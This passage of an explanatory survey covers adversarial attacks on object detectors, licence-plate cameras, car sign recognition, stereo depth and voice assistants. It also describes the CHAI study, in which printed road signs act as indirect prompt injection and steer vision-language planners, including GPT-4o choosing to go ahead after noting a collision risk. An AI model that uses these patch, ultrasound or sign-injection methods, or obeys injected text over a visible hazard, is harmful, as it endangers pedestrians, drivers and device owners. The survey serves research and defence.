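ShapeShifter, a 2018 experiment by Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, attacked the label instead. It targeted Faster R-CNN and, like the attack by Xie and colleagues, changed the class scores of all the proposed regions together. It also used expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. The pattern covered only the red part of a stop sign and left the white lettering readable. Faster R-CNN labelled the printed signs as other objects, such as a person or a sports ball, and the tests included video from a moving car. A wrong label may be more or less dangerous than a missing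 box, depending on how the product treats each class.

Stop signs are easy to attack because they all look nearly the same, so the attacker knows in advance what will surround the pattern. People are harder to hide from a detector because they differ in build, clothing and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, tried to do this in a 2019 paper that Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* identifies as *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*. According to the World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019), they printed a colourful patch that a person could hang around the neck. The patch hid test subjects from the detector.

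Thys and his colleagues tried lowering the objectness, the class probability and the product of the two. According to Cao and colleagues, lowering the highest objectness score worked best, and many later researchers adopted it. This may be because low objectness reduces the score for every class at once, while an attack on the class "person" may only move the probability to another class and leave a box on the person.

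### Newer patches, on screen and outdoors

The 2019 method is still effective. In their 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues compared their own transferable patch with several older ones, including a version of the KU Leuven patch computed on YOLOv5. On everyday photographs from the MS-COCO collection, YOLOv5's mAP was 58.9 percent with a plain grey patch, 25.2 percent with the old method and 23.6 percent with the new one. On a second collection, PASCAL VOC, the old method lowered YOLOv5's mAP slightly further than the new one, to 18.6 percent compared with 19.2.

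The improvement was larger on SSD, which neither patch was trained against. The new patch lowered SSD's mAP on MS-COCO to 32.1 percent, and the old one lowered it to 37.5 percent. Seven years of research seem to have improved attacks on a known detector very little, at least in this comparison, and attacks on an unknown one modestly.

All of these figures come from pasting the patch into image files. Zhu and colleagues also rendered their patch onto trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the detector misplaced boxes and reported objects that weren't there. They then printed the patch and filmed it on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. They claim high success rates for these physical tests but don't report the rates or the number of attempts. They publish only example pictures, which show that the printed patch can work but not how often.

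Cao and colleagues' 2025 study also used pasted patches, but it applied a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if no box overlaps the pedestrian. This excludes a common result in which the patch breaks one good box into several poor ones, which lowers mAP without hiding anyone. The patches' best success rate on unfamiliar image collections was 54 percent, about the same as the 52 percent on unfamiliar detectors.

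In these rates, Cao and colleagues count an image as a success if the patch hides at least one person in it, because one undetected pedestrian is enough to cause a collision. If an image contains five people and the patch hides each with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, the image counts as a success 41 percent of the time. The measure is reasonable for safety, but 52 percent is not the chance that the patch hides a particular person.

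Image resolution is another obstacle that older tests did not reveal. Researchers usually compute patches on images about 600 pixels across, but driving images are often 1,200 pixels across or more. A pedestrian fills a smaller part of these larger images, and patches made on the smaller images performed poorly on them. Cao and colleagues had to preserve the person's absolute size during training to make their patch work on the larger images.

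Simulators make comparisons fairer. *PADetBench* (2024) tested 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors under the same simulated conditions, which outdoor trials can't do because the light changes between runs. However, a simulator includes only the effects its developers modelled. Printing alone can ruin a perturbation that works perfectly in a file, so a good result in simulation is mainly a reason to run the physical test.

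Some recent work still tests attacks on classifiers, whose task is easier than a detector's. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) places simple black or white stickers in the same position on every street sign, so that an attacker wouldn't need a new design for each. This would make the attack much more practical, but Lu and colleagues' 2017 objection applies to these tests too.

These studies tested appearing attacks less than hiding attacks. Eykholt and colleagues used innocuous-looking stickers to make a detector report nonexistent objects, but called the results preliminary. The false boxes in Zhu and colleagues' simulation were a by-product of a hiding attack. In principle, a poster lying on the road could create a false obstacle, but the pattern would have to work at a shallow viewing angle and while its apparent size changed rapidly as the car approached.

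Detectors also mislabel objects when nobody has attacked them. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) collected 7,934 unmodified photographs, containing 9,943 objects, that leading detectors misclassified with high confidence. EfficientDet-D7, one of the strongest detectors of its time, had an mAP 74.5 percent lower on these photographs than on the standard MS-COCO test images. Because the photographs were selected for failures, they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. They show that a confident wrong label is not by itself a sign of an attack.

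### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

In the most widely reported recent test of a commercial detector, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026, cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a high-contrast pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety. Flock's roadside cameras read number plates for American police, and the system can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage and roof rack, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. The camera recorded the Yaris as usual, but the software reportedly didn't classify it as a car. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* points out that if the software doesn't draw a box around a car, it never enters the car in the database, so a later search can't find it.

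Swearingen had spent a year on the project, which he calls noRecognition. According to TechSpot, his software generates a pattern, tests it against a detector, and changes it if the detector still finds the object. He says he ran about 31 million such tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried.

Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* collects the project's own caveats, which make this claim much narrower. The scores come from digital tests with simulated printing and filming, and the software had full access to the detectors' weights. One detector had been extracted from a real installed camera, and the best result against it was 148 non-detections in 240 attempts, or 61.7 percent. No single pattern worked against all 11 detectors. Swearingen said in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can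 these garments scramble them all?* that he was still looking for a pattern that works across many models at once.

The full video, which the YouTube channel Donut Media released in September, shows the wrap working less well than the first reports suggested. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gives the main results. The system identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90 percent confidence. When only the body was wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern appeared to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

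According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75 percent. If so, the wrap had to lower the score by little more than 15 points. The project's digital tests used a threshold of 25 percent, which is much harder for an attacker to get below. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, and Flock has not confirmed the 75 percent figure in any of these accounts. Still, the pattern on the body alone wasn't enough for what looks like the easier task. Bitdefender notes that Swearingen also had trouble with the wheels, which an ordinary wrap doesn't cover.

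Hackers later removed a Flock camera from above a road and gave its data to Wired and 404 Media, whose findings appear in The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026). The camera took roughly 28 to 100 photographs whenever something moved into view, then searched them for vehicles and plates. If one detection is enough to log a car, the wrap has to work in every photograph. At a success rate of 61.7 percent per photograph, the chance of avoiding detection in 28 independent photographs is about one in 750,000. The real chance must be much higher because photographs taken moments apart are very similar, but that rate still clearly overstates the protection on a real road.

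The evidence is therefore one demonstration with one car and one camera, by a researcher who was raising money for the project. His crowdfunding campaign began with a $5,000 target and had passed $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. In August neither raw logs nor an independent audit was available, and the accounts of the video include no response from Flock and no replication by anyone else. A heavily wrapped car can plausibly escape a Flock camera sometimes, but the test does not establish how often, at what distances or in what light.

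### Clothes and number plates

The crowdfunding campaign sells shirts and neck gaiters, each with its own pattern. The pattern usually repeats in tiles, because tiles survive when the fabric is cut and some stay in view whichever way the wearer turns. Lim, Davis and colleagues (2020) had earlier tested posters and clothes printed with patterns that suppress objectness, and measured how well the effect transferred between detectors. Clothes are a difficult surface because they fold and stretch as the wearer moves, and the attacker has to account for these changes when searching for a pattern.

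Other designers try to make detectors mislabel the wearer. The Manifesto Collection by the Italian brand Capable is meant to get the wearer classified as a dog, a zebra or a giraffe, according to Assodigitale. Either kind of garment can stop working when an operator installs a new model. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a set of looks meant to defeat face detection, and he now warns that they no longer work. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera makers can't train on them. So buyers have no simple way to check whether a shirt works against the cameras in their own town. A shirt that hides a body from a person detector may also leave the face exposed to facial recognition, which is a separate task.

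A number plate reader has to find the plate and then read the characters, and either step can fail. Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025) reports that the journalist Benn Jordan developed a transparent sticker that leaves a plate readable to people but not to the software. Depending on the sticker's pattern, the software either missed the plate or returned the wrong characters. A misreading could be worse for other people, because the wrong characters may belong to somebody else's car.

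Plate readers make similar mistakes without an attacker. In the logs of the dismantled Flock camera, the software cropped bumper stickers and dealership frames as if they were plates, and in one video it did the same with a flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. These errors are accidental versions of an appearing attack, and they show that ordinary decoration near a plate can confuse the detection step, before any software tries to read the characters.

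The law may limit these methods more than the technology does. According to Centrum.cz, Czech law does not directly ban patterned wraps, but it forbids drivers to cover a plate or make it harder to read. It also requires the front side windows to let through 70 percent of the light. The version of the wrap that finally worked on the Yaris would probably break the window rule.

### Tracking, evasion and wrongful stops

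Whether a successful hiding attack is harmful depends on who uses it and why. Police use plate readers to find stolen cars and people they are looking for, and about 4,500 police agencies use Flock, according to company material reported by Centrum.cz. The same wrap would help both a driver who merely objects to being tracked and one fleeing a serious crime. Its conspicuous pattern limits this benefit, since any officer with a description of the Yaris could pick it out at once. A transparent plate sticker would not make the car stand out in this way.

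The main argument for evading the cameras is the scale of the tracking. *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025) describes a lawsuit over the use of 176 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. According to the suit, the system logged Lee Schmidt, a retired veteran who was not wanted for anything, 526 times between mid-February and early July, and his co-plaintiff, Crystal Arrington, 849 times in roughly the same period. One reason Swearingen gives for his work is that he felt uneasy about attending a protest where cameras might track the participants.

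Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, rejects the criticism. He told NPR that the company doesn't own or sell the data and that cities decide how long to keep it and whom to share it with (NPR report carried by OPB, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, 2026). His response addresses concerns about the company more than concerns about the police, who are the main users of the data. Drivers also have no practical way to opt out, and some people have turned to vandalising the cameras, a cruder method than adversarial patterns. NPR found local reports of such vandalism in at least 36 states.

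Wrongful stops harm people who were not trying to evade anything. The automotive journalist Joel Feder was detained in 2026 after a Flock camera flagged the press car he was driving as stolen. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the explanation that police had searched for "34 DTM", while Feder's plate was "34 10 DTM". A Flock representative said that the software had read the plate correctly and matched it because it contained the characters in the search, and the software had no instruction to reject plates with extra characters.

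According to that account, the model recognized the characters correctly, and the harm came from an incomplete police entry and a matching rule that accepted part of a plate. A more accurate neural network would not have prevented the stop. Requiring a complete match would have prevented it, but would also miss stolen cars whose plates the police know only in part.

Error rates for plate readers are hard to interpret for the same reason. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* cites an audit by the Los Angeles police in which 32 percent of Flock cameras' stolen-car alerts were false. It also cites a report from Roseville, California, that the cameras there read plates correctly only 29 percent of the time. The first figure may include errors caused by outdated police records and partial matches as well as misread plates. The second measures only plate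 reading, but it comes from one town and is weak evidence about cameras elsewhere.

The consequences for the driver are the same whatever caused the error. ACLU of Minnesota's *Communities should reject surveillance products* warns that plate-reader errors can lead police to hold innocent people at gunpoint with their hands behind their heads, and it urges towns to refuse products whose makers don't allow independent testing. Such testing would have to cover every step from the police entry to the alert, because the system that led to Feder's detention would have passed a test of the camera's reading alone.

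## From a misread scene to what a vehicle does

In a car, a detector's output passes through several stages before it affects how the car moves. Tracking software links the boxes from one camera image to the next, other sensors help measure distances, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and the steering and brakes carry out the plan. In most cars, a human driver can override the system. Any of these stages can correct a wrong detection or make its effects worse.

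### From boxes to braking

A tracker predicts where each known object should appear in the next image and looks for a new box near there. If it finds one, it updates the object's position and speed. If it doesn't, it usually keeps the object for a short time, because a lamp post or a passing van may have blocked the view. At 20 images a second, a tracker that waits one second before dropping an object can keep it through 20 misses in a row. A pattern that hid a cyclist in every other image would halve the detector's recall but barely affect the track.

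Errors that build up steadily are harder to correct, because the tracker treats a drifting box as movement. If the box around a parked van slides 5 centimetres towards the car's lane in each image, each box is close to the one before it, but the tracker calculates a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. The planner then predicts that the van will be 2 metres further over in two seconds.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses this effect as an attack. The camouflage stays the same, but the detected box shifts progressively as the approaching car's viewing angle changes. In one example, the driving system predicted that the camouflaged object would move into the car's path, and the car braked unnecessarily. In another, the car gave up overtaking. Both examples involved research driving systems, and the attack may work less well with other sensors, trackers or planners, according to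 the paper.

A later stage can also correct an error too late. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 13.4 metres a second and, braking at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 13 metres to stop. If the detector first finds a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the software has about 0.9 seconds to confirm the detection and apply the brakes. If a pattern delays the first detection until the pedestrian is 10 metres away, the car will hit them at about 14 miles per hour even if it brakes fully at once. The timing of the missed images therefore matters more than their number, since ten misses in a row can be fatal when the pedestrian is 20 metres away but do little harm at 80 metres.

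### Four commercial cars and 30 tests

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed attacks on the traffic sign recognition systems of four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. These systems read road signs through a windscreen camera and show them on a display. Earlier tests of such attacks on commercial cars had each used only one model. To protect the manufacturers, they do not say which four of these five models they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

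One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign type. Wang and colleagues reproduced three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models: the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the attacks in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They computed each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, for a total of 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations.

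They drove each car towards the sign on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and repeated every test three times. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. This measures how the whole system performs, whereas most earlier papers reported rates for individual images.

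The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop sign display of the car that recognised both signs. No attack worked on that car's speed limit display.

The published transfer rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The sticker method had the lowest rate, at 18.9 percent, but it produced one of the two successes. The attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had the highest, at 89.8 percent, and had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

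The overall rate averages results from very different cars. Two of the six attacks on the vulnerable stop sign display worked every time, while no attack worked on the other three cars. Three runs are too few to measure reliability. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures could be attacks that work occasionally. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

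If a car only displays the signs it detects, a successful attack removes a symbol from the dashboard. The driver can still see a stop sign with a few stickers on it. The attack is more dangerous if the driver relies on the display, or if the car brakes for signs, as some Teslas do.

### Signs that stay in memory

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues found this by showing a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the place where it had been. The three cars still responded. For example, the speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot. Ordinary tracking typically keeps a missing object for less than three seconds. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car drops the sign from memory based on its own position rather than on elapsed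 time.

This makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. If the camera has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack must work every time, because one correct detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack needs to work only once. If the hiding attack works at moment $j$ with probability $p_j$, and the appearing attack with probability $q_j$, their overall success rates are

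$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - q_j)$$

Suppose the car has 20 chances to detect a sign on each pass and, for illustration, that they are independent. A hiding attack with a 90 percent success rate per chance succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of passes. An appearing attack with only a 10 percent success rate per chance succeeds in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. To succeed in half of all passes, the hiding attack would need a success rate of about 97 percent per chance, while the appearing attack would need only about 3 percent.

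Real detection moments are not independent, because consecutive views of a sign look similar. In the extreme case, where a pattern works either throughout a pass or not at all, a hiding attack would succeed in 90 percent of passes and an appearing attack in 10 percent. The true figures probably lie between those for this case and those for full independence, depending on how much the view changes during the approach.

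Speed matters too, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour, the car park's limit. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed, compared with under four at 30 miles per hour. If each second is an independent chance to detect the sign, an attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding it each second succeeds in about 10 percent of the slow passes and 66 percent of the fast ones. The car park tests may therefore make the three cars with this memory look safer than they would be at normal speeds.

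Wang and colleagues also used these formulas to reassess the older attacks at speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour. They printed the patterns, measured them outdoors on research models with known weights, and calculated what a car with this kind of memory would do. The sticker method hid the stop sign in 56.8 percent of images on average, but its calculated success rate over a whole approach was only 6.6 percent. It hid the sign in almost every image at 20 to 30 metres but in only 10 percent at 5 to 10 metres, where the car would have detected and stored it. For the most consistent attack, from *Seeing isn't Believing*, the corresponding rates were 87.1 and 45.1 percent.

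On models with unknown weights, the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had a calculated success rate of 64.2 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the paper's hiding attack. The car park tests covered only hiding attacks, so they did not confirm these figures on a commercial car.

Spatial memorisation can't fully explain why most attacks failed on the commercial cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Some of the difference must come from the detectors themselves, which the manufacturers keep secret. Wang and colleagues therefore call spatial memorisation only one potential major factor.

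Other researchers have fooled commercial driver-assistance systems with false objects. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) fooled a Tesla and a Mobileye camera with projected images of people and road signs, and some of the signs needed to appear for only a fraction of a second. In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent reported that small stickers on the road could make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the wrong lane. Lane markings guide the steering continuously, so an error in detecting them can move the car. These tests used software that is now several years old.

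### Two cameras, one distance

A car can identify an object correctly and still misjudge its distance. A stereo camera has two lenses a short way apart, and the software measures how far each point shifts between the two images. This shift, called the disparity $d$, gives the distance

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the gap between the lenses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 12 centimetres, a shift of 20 pixels means the object is 6 metres away.

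To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images, which is difficult on a repeating pattern. If stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 10, 20 and 30 pixels match about equally well. They correspond to distances of 12, 6 and 4 metres. If the software chooses 30 pixels when the true shift is 20, the object appears a third closer than it is.

Sara Rampazzi and her team exploited this ambiguity, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made the perception system place part of the vehicle closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site, and found the same weakness in several sensors,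 conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi points out that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

The university's September 2026 announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often a fence would make a car brake. Repetition alone may not be enough to mislead a model. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern, and the model estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Both results can be right, since the effect may depend on the pattern's spacing, its size in the image and the method used to match the two views. The Florida team also found that a small pattern could work if placed strategically.

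Unnecessary braking mainly endangers people in the vehicles behind. Missing an obstacle can be more dangerous, because the car may not brake for whoever is in front of it. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an object with a texture that makes its estimated depth blend into the background. In a complete research perception system, this led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

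A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing the images from its two lenses, so the second lens isn't an independent check on the first. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study attacks in which scratches on a camera lens shift the estimated depth. If a scratch distorts one image, the software has no third image to show which of the two is wrong.

Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, provide a more independent check. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink* (Ismail, 2026) reports an example from Mobileye in which a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a radar and a lidar, detect an obstacle. If each sensor independently misses one obstacle in 100, at least two miss the same obstacle about 3 times in 10,000. If an attacker makes the camera miss every time, the car fails to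 brake whenever either of the other sensors also misses, which is about 2 times in 100. The radar and lidar still make up for the camera's misses 98 percent of the time, but the attack makes a failure nearly 70 times as likely.

Radar and lidar can help to detect an obstacle, but they don't help much with checking the wording of a sign. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that carmakers combine the camera with other sources, such as maps, when reading signs. They found none for 12 of the 13 brands they identified as offering sign recognition.

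### Signs that a planner obeys

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to decide what the car should do. Such a model could follow a handwritten sign at roadworks, which a detector with a fixed list of objects could not. But it may also follow a sign that an attacker has put up. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) classes this as indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the model through the car's surroundings.

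*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find effective signs. One language model proposed short commands and received feedback on which had changed the target model's decision. A second search then adjusted the sign's visual design. The attacker did not need access to the target's weights, but had to be able to query the model and know the instructions its developers had given it. Each sign also had to work across many images, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

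They tested the signs on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about images from six cameras and then chooses an action. In a typical scene, the car had stopped at a crossing while people walked in front of it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the attack produced the action the attacker wanted in 81.8 percent of attempts. On images not used to design the sign, the rate was 81.9 percent, compared with 2.1 percent without a sign.

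InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, selected the attacker's action on 51.3 percent of the new images when the sign was present. It selected that action 33.1 percent of the time without any sign, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points. A planner that makes a third of these choices wrongly would be unsafe even without an attack.

Burbano and colleagues then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle with another such vehicle blocking its path. GPT-4o output an instruction to go ahead in 87.8 percent of trials when the sign was on the obstacle, 92.5 percent when it was beside the route, and 4.3 percent when there was no sign. The attack worked less well on InternVL, where the corresponding figures were 54.3, 42.1 and 17.4 percent.

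In one trial, GPT-4o identified the obstacle, read the sign and stated that moving forward could cause a collision. It still output a command to move forward, giving as its reason that the sign suggested it was safe. More accurate detection would not have prevented this error, because the model had already identified the obstacle and the collision risk but gave the sign too much weight.

Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car. The DriveLM tests used existing driving photographs, so the model could not change its decision as the scene developed. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, had no special training for driving. The high success rates show that a vision-language model can give a sign priority over an obvious danger, but they can't be used to estimate the risk from cars now on the road.

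Mobileye told Ismail that the attack would be a concern only if a driving system relied solely on a model of this kind, and that its own products use several models and separate safety checks. A source at an unnamed self-driving company said that vision-language models had not yet had sole control of a production car. Both have an interest in reassuring the public, but the point about separate checks is sound, because a check can still override a planner that follows a false sign if radar detects somebody in the way.

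That protection works only if there is something to detect. A false sign could send a car the wrong way into an empty one-way street, where the sensors would find no obstacle until another car arrived. A map that marks the street as one-way would help more. Mobileye says it also collects data from other vehicles and gives less weight to a new sign if they did not follow it. However, when roadworks are new, no vehicles have followed the genuine signs yet either. Burbano and colleagues argue that ignoring all text would lose one of the main benefits of these models, so the planner has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the circumstances.

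### When nobody attacks and the driver doesn't intervene

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash was an accident and involved no adversarial input, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 findings show how an error can pass through every stage of a driving system.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away, which left ample distance to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the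 road. If it had kept those positions, it could have predicted her path even with the wrong label.

About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid unnecessary hard braking on false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. The only remaining protection was the human operator, who was looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

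Perception can also fail because the camera image is poor. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after reports of four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The cars that crashed were using the driver-assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency planned to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and the agency did not describe the crashes as attacks. Tesla tells drivers to supervise the system at all times, but glare or fog that obscures the camera image may also prevent the driver from seeing the road.

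## Voice systems that act on hidden commands

A voice assistant waits for a wake word such as "Alexa", passes the speech that follows to a recogniser, works out the request from the transcript and carries it out. Unlike a car with radar, an assistant usually has no second sensor to check what its microphone picked up. If the recogniser outputs "open the garage door", the rest of the system generally treats the command as the owner's.

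Attackers can deliver a voice command without people nearby recognising it. They can distort speech until it sounds like noise, send the command as ultrasound, or add a perturbation to ordinary speech or music.

### Noise and ultrasound

*Hidden Voice Commands*, a 2016 paper by Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, turned spoken commands into sounds that a speech recogniser still recognised but people mostly heard as garbled noise. A recogniser reduces each frame of sound to a short list of acoustic features, and many different sounds produce nearly the same list. The researchers took the features of a spoken command and built a new sound from them.

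People do hear the noise, though, and *Did you hear that?* (2018) points out that this can make them suspicious. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) recreated these commands and measured an average intelligibility of 0.57 on a standard scale where clear speech scores close to 1. They took this as a sign that listeners might even make out the words.

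Ultrasound avoids this problem because people can't hear frequencies above about 20 kilohertz. *DolphinAttack* (2017), by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, used it to send spoken commands. The method relies on a small imperfection in microphones and their amplifiers, whose output is not exactly proportional to the incoming sound $s$. It also contains a little of the sound's square:

$$\text{output} = a\,s + b\,s^2$$

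Squaring creates new frequencies. If the incoming sound consists of two tones, at 40 and 41 kilohertz, the squared term contains a tone at the difference, 1 kilohertz, which is easily audible on the recording although nobody in the room could hear it. To send speech, the attacker varies the strength of a single ultrasonic tone of frequency $f$ in step with the waveform of a spoken command, $m(t)$. The squared term is then

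$$\left[(1+m)\cos(2\pi f t)\right]^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + m + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + \text{terms near } 2f$$

*Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) illustrates how a filter behind the microphone removes the ultrasonic terms. This leaves the command $m$, with some distortion from $m^2$. The recogniser transcribes this command correctly, so a more accurate network would not stop the attack. The hardware creates the audible command, and the model contributes by treating the slightly distorted signal as human speech.

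*Did you hear that?* reports that an earlier system called Backdoor used the same effect to block recording in places such as cinemas.

*SUAD* (2025) lists cost, distance and the need for a clear line of sight as practical limits of earlier inaudible attacks, and tries to avoid them by sending ultrasound through solid materials. Another attack, NUIT, uses frequencies near the upper limit of hearing and can hide commands in YouTube videos or Zoom calls, according to *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant*. A television could send a command to a phone in the same room this way. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* combines two methods by using ultrasound to deliver an adversarial perturbation while the user is talking, which changes how the recogniser transcribes the user's words.

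### Any sentence, from any recording

An attacker can hide a command in an ordinary-sounding song or voicemail by perturbing the recording. Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that such a recording could be made to produce any transcript the attacker chose. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, with full knowledge of its weights.

DeepSpeech outputs a probability for every character in each of 50 frames per second. Carlini and Wagner used the loss from connectionist temporal classification, which for a target sentence $t$ is

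$$\ell(x+\delta, t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(t)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Each $\pi$ is a frame sequence that reduces to the target after merging repeats and deleting blanks, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of its character in frame $i$. Suppose the target is "on" and the audio has three frames. The network gives "o", "n" and the blank probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first frame, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the second, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the third. Five sequences reduce to "on", with a dash marking a blank: "oon", "onn", "o–n", "–on" and "on–". Their probabilities are 0.192, 0.192, 0.256, 0.024 and 0.024, which add up to 0.688, so the word is likely even though no single sequence is. The attacker can therefore raise the probability of "on" without deciding in advance when each letter should occur.

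The search also has to keep the perturbation quiet. Carlini and Wagner measured its loudness relative to the original recording by comparing their peaks:

$$dB_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

The researchers looked for a perturbation that made the loss small and stayed below a loudness limit. Each time they found one, they lowered the limit and searched again, until they could no longer find one.

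Carlini and Wagner tested DeepSpeech on 100 recordings, with ten randomly chosen wrong sentences as targets for each, and counted a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly. Every attempt succeeded. The perturbations averaged −31 decibels relative to the original recording, or about 2.8 percent of its peak, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Ninety-five percent of the perturbations fell between −45 and −15 decibels, or 0.6 to 18 percent of the original peak. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music without speech as a chosen sentence needed louder perturbations, averaging −20 decibels, or 10 percent. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing, which is more useful for suppressing a transcript than for giving a command.

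The results don't fit the simple linear explanation of adversarial examples very well. The single-step fast gradient sign method could cause errors but not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then stopped falling, so the attack needed repeated steps.

The attack worked when the researchers fed the audio file directly into DeepSpeech, but failed when they played the audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech could also stop the quietest perturbations from working. Carlini and Wagner could make the attack survive such noise by making the perturbation about 10 decibels louder, and survive MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder. For a perturbation that starts at −31 decibels, a 15-decibel increase would bring its peak amplitude to about 16 percent of the original audio's.

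### Hiding sound under louder sound

Peak loudness is only a rough guide to what people hear. They may notice a quiet hiss during a pause but miss a much stronger sound beneath a loud note of similar pitch, an effect called auditory masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking to decide where to put the perturbation.

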